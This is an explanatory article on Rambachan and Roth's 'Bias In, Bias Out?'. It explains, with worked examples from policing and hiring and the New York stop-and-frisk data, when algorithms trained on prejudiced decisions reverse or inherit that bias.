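# Rambachan and Roth's "Bias In, Bias Out?": when biased training data do and do not produce biased algorithms

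## The belief that biased data make biased algorithms

In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020), the economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth tested the belief that an algorithm trained on a biased person's decisions must inherit the bias. They proved that when discrimination affects only who enters the training data, the algorithm can become more favourable to a group as the decision-maker discriminates more against that group. They called this bias reversal. They also showed that algorithms trained in other common ways do inherit the bias.

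The algorithms are prediction tools. A developer gathers records of past cases, each with some facts about a person (age, prior convictions, schooling) and an outcome, called the label, such as whether a borrower repaid or a defendant came back to court. The developer then fits a statistical rule that estimates the label from the facts. An institution scores new people with the rule and searches, hires, lends to or detains those whose score passes some cut-off. Such tools are now common. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a 2019 estimate that over 60 percent of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions, and they describe similar tools in hiring and lending. Since the records usually result from human decisions, a natural worry is that the rule will reproduce the prejudice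 of the people who made them.

### How legal scholars stated the belief

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014), an essay published in the California Law Review in 2016, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst wrote that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with" and that imperfect data often let algorithms "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers". They were disagreeing with advocates of data mining, who had promised that it would take human bias out of decisions.

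Barocas and Selbst (2015) explained the mechanism more fully in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. They said that data mining draws general lessons from examples, and that the examples can mislead in two ways.

The assessments used as training examples may reflect past prejudice. As Barocas and Selbst put it, "The computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth." If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a computer trained on those decisions may do the same. If an employer has underrated disabled workers who performed as well as their colleagues, the personnel records will show them as weaker workers, and nothing in the records will correct the error.

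The training examples may also be skewed. An employer who has refused to hire people from some group has few records of how they perform. Suppose the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones who do. A rule fitted to the whole staff will then mostly reward the younger employees' credentials.

A much older case closely fits the first of these patterns. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program for part of its admissions process from 1982 to 1986. The Eticas Foundation says the school based the program on past screenings, and that the program denied interviews to as many as 60 applicants because they were women or had names that did not sound European. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality charged the school with racial and sexual discrimination. Because the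 examples were the staff's own choices, a program that matched them well was bound to reproduce the staff's prejudice.

By 2019 scholars in several fields were repeating the general point. *Locked Out by Big Data* (2020), a law article, quotes the philosopher Mathias Risse's warning that algorithms in health care, insurance and parole could be racist or sexist because "the learning they do draws on sexism or racism". The original essay is still a standard reference. Kim and Eisler (2026), in the Stanford Law Review Online, cite it for the ways in which data mining discriminates, including through biased training data. Rambachan and Roth call the belief "folk wisdom".

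### Two claims under one slogan

The slogan "bias in, bias out" adapts the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". It is also the title of an article on risk assessment in criminal justice by the law professor Sandra Mayson. Rambachan and Roth's main title differs from hers only by a question mark, but their argument is quite different.

Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that the underlying source of racial inequality in risk assessment is prediction itself. All prediction relies on the assumption that the future will resemble the past if nobody intervenes. If an event happened more often to Black people than to white people in the past data, a competent forecast will show it happening more often to Black people in the future. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror. An algorithm reflects the past more clearly than a judge's intuition does, but both reflect the same unequal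 history.

The event that a tool predicts therefore matters most. Most American tools claim to predict crime but predict arrest, since no one has a full record of who commits crimes. Mayson calculated that in 2017 the arrest rate for Black people was at least twice the rate for white people in every category of crime except drunk driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness, and about seven times the white rate for murder and robbery. Such gaps can have two sources.

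Biased policing can distort the data. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it far more often, so marijuana arrests are a skewed measure of marijuana use. Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, recalls that three past arrests were a bad sign for a white man there but meant little for a Black man, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. An algorithm that ignored race would treat the two men as equal risks.

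The other source is a real difference in how often the event occurs. Mayson's examples include high-stakes financial crime, which white men commit disproportionately because they hold most of the senior posts in finance. Where crimes of poverty vary by race, Mayson blames segregation and deprivation and rejects any idea of an inborn tendency. Mayson takes no position on whether the gap in arrests for violence comes from policing or from offending, but the remedy depends on the answer. If the data are distorted, a developer can look for a better label, and should give up the tool if there is none. If the data are accurate, a developer can close the gap in predictions only by making the predictions worse, and Mayson would rather respond to risk with support instead of restraint.

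People who repeat the slogan may mean that prejudiced decisions corrupt the data, or they may mean, with Mayson, that prediction in an unequal society carries past inequality forward even when the data are accurate. Rambachan and Roth test only the claim about corrupted data. They hold the population fixed, including any real difference between groups, and ask how the algorithm changes as the decision-maker becomes more prejudiced. Someone who shares Mayson's view could accept their theorem in full. Rambachan and Roth also take no stance on whether the algorithm treats a group fairly at any given level of prejudice. They place Mayson among the legal scholars who argued that automation will magnify discrimination because of historical bias in training data, but that description fits Barocas and Selbst much better.

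Even the claim about corrupted data is broader than their main result, which concerns only prejudice that determines who gets into the data. Rambachan and Roth assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, so the result does not cover label bias, such as when police fabricate evidence against one group. They also assume away the problems of small samples, so their theory does not address Barocas and Selbst's worry that an employer may have too few records of some group to learn anything reliable about it.

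### Selective labels

In many of these settings, an outcome is recorded only if the decision-maker takes a certain action. The police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if an officer searches them. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a firm learns how productive an applicant is only if it hires them. In bail decisions, the action is release, because a defendant who waits for trial in jail cannot miss a court date. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and pointed out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases.

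A decision-maker picked the people in the training data. Officers search people who seem likely to be carrying contraband, so the people they search generally carry it more often than the people they let pass. Judges release defendants who seem safe. A rule trained only on the people searched or only on the defendants released is therefore based on a selected group, and it may be wrong about everyone else. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, who study bail, add that this selection makes it harder to measure whether an algorithm discriminates.

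The best-known attempt to work around the problem is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained an algorithm to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released. Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. But no one could observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

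The study first avoids that question by comparing strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases are assigned more or less at random. A strict judge's extra detentions should come from the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases, and the outcomes for those people are known. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only about a third came from that group. *The Selective Labels Problem* turns the same idea into a general method for comparing algorithms with people.

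To estimate what would happen if the algorithm ranked everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar files. This method is reliable only if whatever else the judges noticed made little difference to the outcomes. On that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42 percent without more missed dates. In either case, it could also reduce racial disparities in jailing. These gains came from data generated by human judges, which seems to conflict with the simplest version of the folk wisdom. But Kleinberg and colleagues did not test that belief, because they did not examine how the algorithm would have differed if the judges had been more or less prejudiced.

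Researchers are still working on the problem of selective labels. D'Amour (2025) discusses new methods for it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, and likewise attributes the core difficulty to data that come from the decision system the researchers hope to improve.

### Taste-based discrimination

To define what it means for a decision-maker to become "more prejudiced", Rambachan and Roth draw on Gary Becker's 1957 book *The Economics of Discrimination*. A taste-based discriminator acts as if treating one group a certain way raised or lowered their own payoff, and so in practice applies a different threshold to that group.

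Suppose an officer thinks a search is worthwhile when the chance of finding contraband is at least one in five. If the officer applies that standard to white pedestrians but searches Black pedestrians when the chance is only one in ten, that is taste-based discrimination. The officer may judge everyone's chances correctly, and the prejudice lies entirely in the lower threshold for Black pedestrians. A prejudiced hiring manager sets a higher threshold for Black applicants, who have to look more productive than white applicants to get the job. Rambachan and Roth's model does not require open hostility, because the extra payoff or cost that shifts the threshold can come from preferences, real costs or misperceptions.

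In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s, the decision-maker applies the same threshold to everyone but uses the average of a person's group to estimate what is unknown about that person. A police officer who discriminates in this way would search a Black pedestrian more readily only because the officer estimated a higher chance of finding contraband.

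Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that their conclusions may change under other models of discrimination, such as one in which decision-makers rely on stereotypes or one in which they judge members of one group less accurately than members of another.

### Unobservables

The last ingredient is information that the decision-maker used but the algorithm never receives. Economists call such information "unobservables", even though the decision-maker observes it. Suppose an officer stops two men of the same age and race, on the same corner at the same hour. One is relaxed. The other keeps a hand pressed to a jacket pocket and will not turn to face the officer. The officer searches the second man and lets the first go. The data list age, race, place and time, but not the men's behavior. An algorithm trained on searches will have only the second man's outcome and will apply it to everyone with the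 same recorded characteristics. It will tend to overestimate how many of them carry contraband.

This works only if the unrecorded information helps predict the outcome, and in bail there is reason to doubt that it does. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the defendants' files, then simulated releasing defendants, starting with those the judges were predicted to be most likely to release. This "predicted judge" did much better than the real judges. Whatever led the judges to depart from the predictions, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, made their decisions worse on balance. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that "the unobservables create noise, not signal," which is a little too strong, since useful impressions could be present but outweighed by the noise. Also, an officer who watches someone on a street corner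 may learn more about them than a judge does in a short hearing.

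## How the model produces bias reversal

In the first version of their paper, posted online in September 2019, Rambachan and Roth called the effect "algorithmic affirmative action". The legal scholar Anupam Chander had already used that phrase in *The Racist Algorithm?* (2017) for a deliberate remedy, in which designers take race and gender into account to make up for existing discrimination. In Rambachan and Roth's model, nobody intends to help the disfavoured group. They changed the term to "bias reversal" in February 2020.

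### The model

In the model, police officers stop pedestrians and decide whom to search. For each pedestrian, X stands for the recorded facts, such as age, gender, place and time, and U stands for the unobservables, such as behaviour. R is 1 if the pedestrian is Black and 0 if white. Y is 1 if the pedestrian is carrying contraband and 0 if not.

An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for every search. A prejudiced officer also gains τ from searching a Black pedestrian, whatever the search turns up. The payoff from a search is therefore Y + τR − c. The officer does not know Y beforehand but can estimate the chance of contraband from everything in view, which is written E[Y | X, U, R]. A search is worthwhile to the officer when

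E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

White pedestrians face a search threshold of c, and Black pedestrians face a lower one, c − τ. The degree of bias, τ, has no other role in the model. The officer correctly estimates each pedestrian's chance of carrying contraband, and pedestrians do not change how often they carry it in response to the searches. Rambachan and Roth note that some earlier economic models of police searches allowed for such a response.

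A data scientist then trains the algorithm on the people the officer searched, using X and R, without correcting for the people who were not searched. With unlimited data and the usual squared-error penalty, the best prediction is the average of Y among searched people with the same X and R. This average is the share of those searches that turned up contraband, which researchers on policing call the hit rate.

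### A worked example

Suppose a group of pedestrians share one value of X, such as men of about the same age on the same corner at the same hour. An officer who watches them can tell apart four equally common types, whose chances of carrying contraband are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. Both racial groups have the same mix of types, so the true average in each is 0.20. The cost of a search, c, is 0.40.

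An officer without prejudice searches only the riskiest type. The hit rate is then 0.45, so the algorithm predicts 0.45 for everyone with this X, in both groups, which is more than double the true rate. As τ rises, the threshold for the disfavoured group falls, and less risky people from that group enter the data.

| Degree of bias (τ) | Threshold for the disfavoured group | Types the officer searches in that group | Prediction for that group | Prediction for the other group |
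|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0 | all four | 0.20 | 0.45 |

When τ reaches 0.40, the officer searches every member of the disfavoured group. The data for that group are then complete, so the algorithm predicts its risk exactly. The officer's standard for the other group has not changed, so the algorithm still overestimates that group's risk. Although the two groups carry contraband equally often, the algorithm now predicts a much lower risk for the group that the officer discriminated against.

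### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 generalizes this result. For any X at which the officer searches at least some Black pedestrians, the prediction for Black pedestrians with that X falls or stays the same as τ rises, while the prediction for white pedestrians does not change. The prediction for Black pedestrians can stay the same because a small increase in prejudice may not lead the officer to search anyone new. In the example, raising τ from 0 to 0.10 has no effect because no type has a risk between 0.30 and 0.40.

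The proof is short. Rambachan and Roth first turn the unrecorded information into a single number, here called V:

V = E[Y | X, U, R] − E[Y | X, R].

V is how much U raises or lowers a person's estimated risk, compared with the average for people of the same race with the same recorded facts. The man with a hand pressed to his jacket pocket has a high V, and the relaxed man has a negative one. The four types in the example have V values of −0.15, −0.10, 0 and 0.25. V averages zero over everyone with the same X and R.

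The search rule can now be written as a cutoff for V. The officer searches when V ≥ T, where

T = c − τR − E[Y | X, R].

Because the officer's estimates are correct, the hit rate among the people searched equals their average estimated risk. The algorithm's prediction is therefore

E[Y | X, R, V ≥ T] = E[Y | X, R] + E[V | X, R, V ≥ T].

The first term on the right is the true average, which does not depend on the officer. The second is the average of V among people above the cutoff, T. For Black pedestrians, T falls as τ rises. Lowering T adds only people whose V is lower than that of everyone already in the data, so the average cannot rise. For white pedestrians, R is 0, so τ drops out of the formula and the prediction does not change.

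The same equation shows why the officer's private information matters. If U were useless for predicting contraband, V would be zero for everyone, and the prediction would equal the true average regardless of the officer's prejudice. If U is useful, the second term is zero or more, because V averages zero over the whole group and the officer keeps only the upper part of its distribution. In this model, the algorithm may therefore overestimate a group's risk but never underestimates it.

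A corollary extends the theorem from predictions to searches. Suppose a police department uses an automated rule to search anyone whose prediction reaches a fixed cut-off. Rambachan and Roth compare two versions of the rule, one based on a more prejudiced officer's records and the other on a less prejudiced officer's. The version based on the less prejudiced officer's records selects every Black pedestrian whom the other version selects. As the officer's prejudice, τ, rises, the share of Black pedestrians searched therefore falls or stays the same, while the share of white pedestrians searched does not change.

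With a cut-off of 0.30, the rule in the example selects everyone in the disfavoured group when τ is 0 or 0.20, and no one in that group when τ is 0.30 or 0.40. It selects everyone in the other group at all four values of τ. It cannot select only the riskiest type, because it does not have access to U. A rule based on the true average of 0.20 would select no one from either group.

### Hiring, where prejudice removes records

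Bias reversal occurs in the model both when prejudice adds members of the disfavoured group to the data, as with a police officer, and when it keeps them out, as with a hiring manager, lender or admissions officer.

The manager's threshold is c for white applicants and c + τ for Black applicants. Black applicants who clear the higher bar tend to have unusually good qualities that are not in the file. The algorithm has only the file, so it links their success to the recorded facts and predicts better outcomes for every Black applicant with the same file.

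Suppose applicants with the same file fall into four equally common types, with chances of succeeding in the job of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their true average is 0.5. A manager with a threshold of 0.4 hires the best three types, so an algorithm trained on those hires predicts 0.6. If prejudice raises the threshold to 0.6, the prediction rises to 0.7. At a threshold of 0.8, the manager hires only the best type, and the prediction is 0.8. In general, raising the cutoff for V never lowers the average V of the applicants above it. The proof for the police model carries over because the hiring model is the same model with the sign of τ reversed.

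Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, restates the result for hiring before comparing the profitability of different algorithms. The recorded signals include education, grades and years of experience, while the unrecorded ones include demeanour and manner of speaking, which come out in an interview. Jin assumes that the signals vary smoothly and that better signals always point to a better applicant. Under these assumptions, every increase in prejudice against the group raises its score, as long as the manager still hires some of its members.

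That last proviso matters more in hiring than in policing. A manager prejudiced enough to reject everyone in a group leaves no outcomes to learn from, so the theorem does not apply. In the example, this happens once the threshold passes 0.8. In policing, extreme prejudice means searching everyone in the group, which produces complete data on it.

### Favourable and accurate predictions

As prejudice increases, the police algorithm becomes more accurate about the disfavoured group and the hiring algorithm becomes less accurate, but both become more favourable to the group. In the police example, the prediction for the group starts 0.25 too high, and the error shrinks to 0.125, then 0.05, then zero. In the hiring example, the error grows from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3.

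The algorithm overestimates in both policing and hiring, but the error has opposite effects on the person. Overestimating the chance of contraband can lead to a search, while overestimating the chance of success can lead to a job. Prejudice against a group makes the overestimate smaller in policing and larger in hiring, and both changes benefit the group. Rambachan and Roth therefore distinguish an algorithm's "favorability" from its statistical bias, which is a systematic gap between its predictions and the true averages.

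Suppose a firm hires anyone whose predicted chance of success is at least 0.65. If the manager's threshold was 0.4, the firm rejects all the Black applicants with this file. If the threshold was 0.6 or 0.8, the firm hires all of them, and half of them fail in the job.

Rambachan and Roth point out that the result also works in the other direction. An algorithm trained on the decisions of someone who practised affirmative action could end up biased against the group that person favoured. In the example, a manager who lowered the threshold to 0.2 would hire everyone with this file, and the prediction would drop to 0.5. That prediction is accurate but less favourable than the 0.6 that the ordinary threshold of 0.4 would have produced.

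### What the theorem does not compare

Theorem 1 compares predictions for one group at different degrees of bias and does not rank one group against another. In the police example, the disfavoured group received the lower prediction because the two groups were identical to begin with. Real groups may differ, and research on detecting discrimination shows how much these differences matter.

Becker, whose account of discrimination the model uses, also proposed what is now called the outcome test for detecting it. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, the police are probably applying a lower threshold to Black drivers. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, use the same fact as Theorem 1, that lowering the threshold for a group can only reduce the success rate of the decisions. An auditor would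 take a low hit rate as a sign of prejudice, while the algorithm, trained on the same searches, estimates a low risk for the group.

But a hit rate depends on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on the search threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) give an example in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. The police search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, whatever their race. They find contraband in 75 percent of searches of white drivers and 50 percent of searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black drivers.

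A small change to this example shows that prejudice against a group can leave its predicted risk unchanged. Suppose the police become prejudiced against white drivers and search any whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 5 percent. They still search only the 75 percent type, so the hit rate stays at 75 percent. An algorithm that predicts from these searches still rates white drivers as riskier than Black drivers, even though white drivers are now the disfavoured group. Theorem 1 holds because the prediction for white drivers has not risen, but it has not fallen either.

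One also cannot infer from the predictions which group the police disfavoured. In another example, Simoiu and colleagues describe two groups with hit rates of 39 and 44 percent. The police could produce these rates by searching the first group at a risk threshold of 30 percent and the second at 35 percent, so that the first group faces the lower threshold. If risk is more spread out in the second group, they could produce the same rates by keeping the first group's threshold at 30 percent and searching the second at 25 percent. The proportions of drivers searched are also the same in both cases, so an algorithm that used only group membership would make identical predictions from the two sets of records.

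Rambachan and Roth offer only a conditional argument about fairness. If an algorithm trained on a prejudiced officer's searches is unfair to Black pedestrians, they argue, then one trained on an unprejudiced officer's searches must be at least as unfair on "any sensible notion of fairness", because it would be harsher to Black pedestrians and treat white pedestrians the same. This seems right, but a lot depends on whether the first algorithm is unfair to Black pedestrians. In the worked example, the unprejudiced officer's data give two identical groups identical predictions, and it is hard to see how that is unfair to one of them in particular. When τ is 0.40, the other group has a complaint, because the algorithm overestimates its risk but not the disfavoured group's.

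The argument also concerns only the algorithm. In the example, the prediction for the disfavoured group is accurate because an officer searched every member of the group, and 80 percent of them were carrying no contraband.

### When officers make mistakes

So far the officer has estimated everyone's risk correctly, which no real officer does. Rambachan and Roth cite the evidence of Kleinberg and colleagues that even experienced judges predict poorly. They therefore add a random error, ε, to the officer's estimate, so that the officer searches when

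E[Y | X, U, R] + ε ≥ c − τR.

They prove that the prediction for the disfavoured group still cannot rise with τ if the errors meet two conditions.

One assumption is independence, meaning that among people with the same X and R, the officer's error is unrelated to U and to whether the person is carrying contraband. Officers can misjudge people at random, but not systematically misread some kind of behaviour. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent people who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty ones. An officer who failed to allow for this would overestimate the chance that nervous people in particular are carrying contraband. The error would then depend on U, so the proof would not apply.

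The other condition is that the errors have an increasing hazard. For machine parts, the hazard at a given age is the rate at which parts that have lasted that long fail, and it increases with age if the parts wear out. For errors, size replaces age, so the hazard at a given size is the density of errors at that size divided by the probability of an error at least that large. If the hazard increases with size, very large errors quickly become rarer as size increases. Errors that follow a bell curve meet this condition.

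The condition is needed because a lower threshold no longer brings in only people who are less risky than everyone already searched. With random errors, it brings in some people at every level of risk. The average risk is sure to fall only if the number of low-risk people searched grows faster, in proportion, than the number of high-risk people. A low-risk person gets searched only when the officer overestimates their risk by a lot, while for a high-risk person a small error or none will do. When the threshold drops slightly, searches at each level of risk grow in proportion to the hazard at the size of error needed. If the hazard increases with size, the low-risk group grows faster and the average falls. (The published proof describes the key derivative as taken with respect to −τ when it is taken with respect to τ, but this slip does not affect the result.)

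Without this condition the result can fail. Suppose half of a group has a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband and the other half has a 50 percent chance. The officer judges the risk correctly nine times in ten, but one time in ten becomes wildly suspicious of whoever is there. If the threshold for a search is 60 percent, the officer searches people only during these lapses, and the hit rate is 30 percent, the group's true average. If prejudice lowers the threshold to 50 percent, the officer searches everyone in the riskier half but still only a tenth of the safer half, and the hit rate rises to about 46 percent. More prejudice has raised the group's predicted risk, even though the lapses are unrelated to who the pedestrian is or how they behave.

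## Other training choices and the stop-and-frisk simulation

Bias reversal depends on what the data scientist trains the algorithm to predict. So far the algorithm has learned to predict Y from data on the people the officer searched. Rambachan and Roth consider two other labels available in the same records. Both produce bias inheritance, meaning that the algorithm's prediction for the disfavoured group rises with the officer's prejudice.

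### Predicting the search

The data scientist can train the algorithm to predict the officer's decision. Let S be 1 if the officer searched a person and 0 if not. This label exists for everyone, so the training data now include the people the officer let go. The best prediction is the share of people with the same X and R whom the officer searched:

E[S | X, R] = P(E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR | X, R).

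By Theorem 3, this share never falls as τ rises for Black pedestrians with any given X. A more prejudiced officer has a lower threshold, and so searches everyone a less prejudiced officer would search, and perhaps others. In the example with four equally common types, an officer without prejudice searches one type, and the algorithm predicts 0.25. The prediction rises to 0.50 when τ is 0.20, to 0.75 when τ is 0.30 and to 1.00 when τ is 0.40. The prediction for the other group stays at 0.25.

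An algorithm of this kind imitates the decision-maker. The admissions program at St George's, which copied the staff's past screening decisions, is a real example.

### Counting unsearched people as innocent

The other label is Y·S, which is 1 only if the officer searched someone and found contraband. It is 0 for everyone else, including people who were carrying contraband but whom nobody searched. In effect, the data scientist fills in every missing outcome with a zero. The prediction is then the search rate multiplied by the hit rate:

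E[Y·S | X, R] = E[S | X, R] × E[Y | X, R, S = 1].

As prejudice grows, the search rate rises and the hit rate falls. Theorem 4 states that for Black pedestrians the product of the two rates never falls, because extra searches can add finds but cannot remove them, and the number of people in the data stays the same. In the example, the officer without prejudice searches 25 percent of the group and finds contraband on 45 percent of those searched, so the product is 0.1125. As prejudice grows, it rises to 0.1625, 0.1875 and then 0.20.

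The proof requires an outcome that cannot be negative. It would not apply to a bank that used the profit or loss on each loan as its label and counted rejected applicants as zero, because an extra loan could lose money.

| Label | Training sample | Disfavoured group at τ = 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | Other group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | People searched | 0.45, 0.325, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.45 | Bias reversal |
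| S | Everyone | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00 | 0.25 | Bias inheritance |
| Y·S | Everyone | 0.1125, 0.1625, 0.1875, 0.20 | 0.1125 | Bias inheritance |

When τ is 0.40, the algorithms trained on Y and on Y·S both predict 0.20 for the disfavoured group, which is its true average. The two groups are identical, but the first algorithm predicts 0.45 for the other group and the second predicts 0.1125. The same accurate prediction therefore puts the disfavoured group at an advantage under the first algorithm and at a disadvantage under the second, where prejudice removes an error that had favoured the group.

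Rambachan and Roth trace the different results to where prejudice enters the data. When the label is Y, every recorded outcome is correct, and prejudice changes only who is in the sample. When the label is S or Y·S, everyone is in the sample whatever the officer does, and prejudice changes the labels. They present this as a formal version of an argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which stresses that people choose which past cases go into a dataset and which outcome the algorithm predicts. For instance, a police department hiring recruits might look for officers who make many arrests or for officers who get on well with the community.

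Bias inheritance also needs weaker assumptions than bias reversal. It does not require the officer to have any useful private information, and Rambachan and Roth show that it still holds when the officer makes random errors of judgement. Their proof works without the increasing-hazard condition, since a lower threshold never reduces the number of searches, however badly the officer judges people. For the officer with occasional lapses, whose hit rate rose with prejudice, the prediction of S for the group facing prejudice rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the prediction of Y·S rises from 0.03 to 0.255. Because the hit rate also rises, all three labels produce bias inheritance in this case.

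### Where developers use these labels

In hiring, prejudice raises the threshold, so bias inheritance means a lower score for the disfavoured group. In the earlier hiring example, as the manager's threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8, an algorithm trained to predict the manager's decision would give scores of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. An algorithm trained on data that count rejected applicants as failures would give 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20.

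Rambachan and Roth say that developers of hiring algorithms commonly use the human decision as the label. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) lists two practical options of this type: training on human screeners' past scores and training on hiring managers' own scores. The second option makes the algorithm agree as closely as possible with the manager, which reduces the diversity gain from using the algorithm.

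Among the works that Rambachan and Roth cite for this practice, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) gives it only limited support. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues examined the websites of 18 vendors of screening tests, eight of which built tests from data on a client's past and current employees. Vendors generally let the client choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales or how long people stayed. These are outcomes for people the firm hired, so such tools are closer to the exercise that produces bias reversal. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) likewise notes that hiring datasets mostly cover applicants the firm hired. But Theorem 1 assumes an unbiased label, and Raghavan and colleagues point out that job evaluations can be biased against minorities. Sales figures probably fit that assumption better than a manager's reviews do.

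Rambachan and Roth illustrate Y·S with a medical example, citing a 2017 article by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer. Many diseases appear in a patient's record only if a doctor tested for them. If doctors test one group less readily and a developer treats every untested patient as healthy, the algorithm will underestimate that group's risk. If doctors then use its predictions to decide whom to test, the group will again get too few tests.

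Arrest records have a similar form. A person without an arrest may have committed no crime or may have committed one that went unnoticed, and a tool trained on arrests treats both cases the same. Mayson's example of marijuana arrests is therefore much closer to Theorem 4 than to Theorem 1.

### Withholding race from the algorithm

So far the algorithm has used race as an input, which the law may forbid. Without race, the algorithm trained on searches predicts the hit rate among all searched people with the same other recorded facts, X. If those facts reveal everyone's race exactly, withholding race leaves bias reversal unchanged. Other researchers usually treat this kind of reconstruction as a source of discrimination, but here it preserves an advantage for the disfavoured group. In the first version of their paper, Rambachan and Roth added that letting an algorithm use group membership may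 sometimes be beneficial.

If the other facts reveal race imperfectly, the gap between the groups' average predictions can move in the opposite direction. Rambachan and Roth give an example with one yes-or-no feature, X, which equals 1 for nearly all white pedestrians and 0 for nearly all Black pedestrians. Suppose a more prejudiced officer starts searching less risky Black pedestrians who have X = 1. The results of those searches lower the prediction for everyone with X = 1, nearly all of whom are white, so prejudice against Black pedestrians helps white pedestrians more. If the newly searched people have X = 0, Black pedestrians benefit more.

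Suppose each group has 1,000 members, one in ten of whom has the value of X typical of the other group. The four risk types are the same as before, and τ rises from 0 to 0.20. If the new searches are all of Black pedestrians with X = 1, the prediction for X = 1 falls from 0.45 to about 0.43, and the average prediction falls by about 0.020 for white pedestrians and 0.002 for Black pedestrians. If the new searches are all of Black pedestrians with X = 0, the average falls by about 0.012 for white pedestrians and 0.107 for Black pedestrians. The perverse effect in the first case is much smaller because few Black pedestrians have X = 1.

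Even the perverse case does not raise any Black pedestrian's predicted risk. The newly searched people are less risky than everyone the officer was already searching, of either race, so they can only lower the averages. In hiring, however, more prejudice can make the algorithm less favourable to Black applicants. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of Black and white applicants with the same file and the four chances of success used earlier. The manager hires white applicants whose chance is at least 0.4 but only Black applicants with the highest chance. A race-blind algorithm trained on the hires predicts 0.65 for everyone. If the manager then stops hiring Black applicants altogether, the prediction drops to 0.60.

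The two alternative labels have the same problem. If an officer searches more Black pedestrians who have a feature typical of white pedestrians, a race-blind algorithm that predicts searches will raise its predictions mostly for white people.

### New York's stop-and-frisk records

Rambachan and Roth illustrate their results with records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk program. As Goel, Rao and Shroff explain in *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), officers filled in a form after each stop, recording the person's race, age, sex and build, the time and place, the reasons for the stop, any frisk or search, and anything found. A frisk is a quick pat-down of outer clothing, and an officer must suspect that the person is armed to conduct one. A full search requires stronger evidence. Between 2008 and 2012, officers frisked 56 percent of the people they stopped and searched 9 percent.

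The choice of label can change which group an algorithm rates higher. According to *Stop-and-Frisk During the Bloomberg Administration (2002-2013)* (2014), by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), officers frisked 54.1 percent of the Black and Latino people they stopped between 2003 and 2013, and 39.6 percent of the white people. They found a weapon on 1.9 percent of the Black and Latino people they frisked and 3.3 percent of the white people. An algorithm whose only input was which of these two groups a person belonged to would rate Black and Latino people higher if it predicted frisks, but white people higher if it predicted weapons among those frisked.

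Treating everyone officers did not frisk as unarmed gives about 1.0 weapon per 100 stops of Black and Latino people and 1.3 per 100 stops of white people, so white people also have the higher rate under this label. This is consistent with Theorem 4, which, like Theorem 1, does not rank the groups.

### How the simulation works

Rambachan and Roth say the records they use cover over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013, but the NYCLU's yearly counts for that period total only 3,133,241 stops. A total of just over 4 million would fit the years 2006 to 2013, so Rambachan and Roth may have misstated the period. The discrepancy does not affect the logic of the simulation, which uses only the searches.

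Rambachan and Roth keep only the records of Black and non-Hispanic white people. The observable facts, X, are age, gender, build, time and location. For the unobservables, U, they use the officer's stated reasons for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object". The dataset includes these reasons, but Rambachan and Roth withhold them from the final algorithms.

Rambachan and Roth randomly split the searches into two parts. They used one part to fit a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, that predicts contraband from X, race and the stated reasons. Goel and colleagues had used the same method on these data, as had Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou.

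They then use this regression to estimate the risk of each person in the other part, and compare the estimate with a threshold for that person's race. If the estimate is above the threshold, they keep the search in the data. Otherwise they "undo" it, treating the person as if never searched. They train three algorithms on the resulting records, one for each label, using X and race but not the stated reasons.

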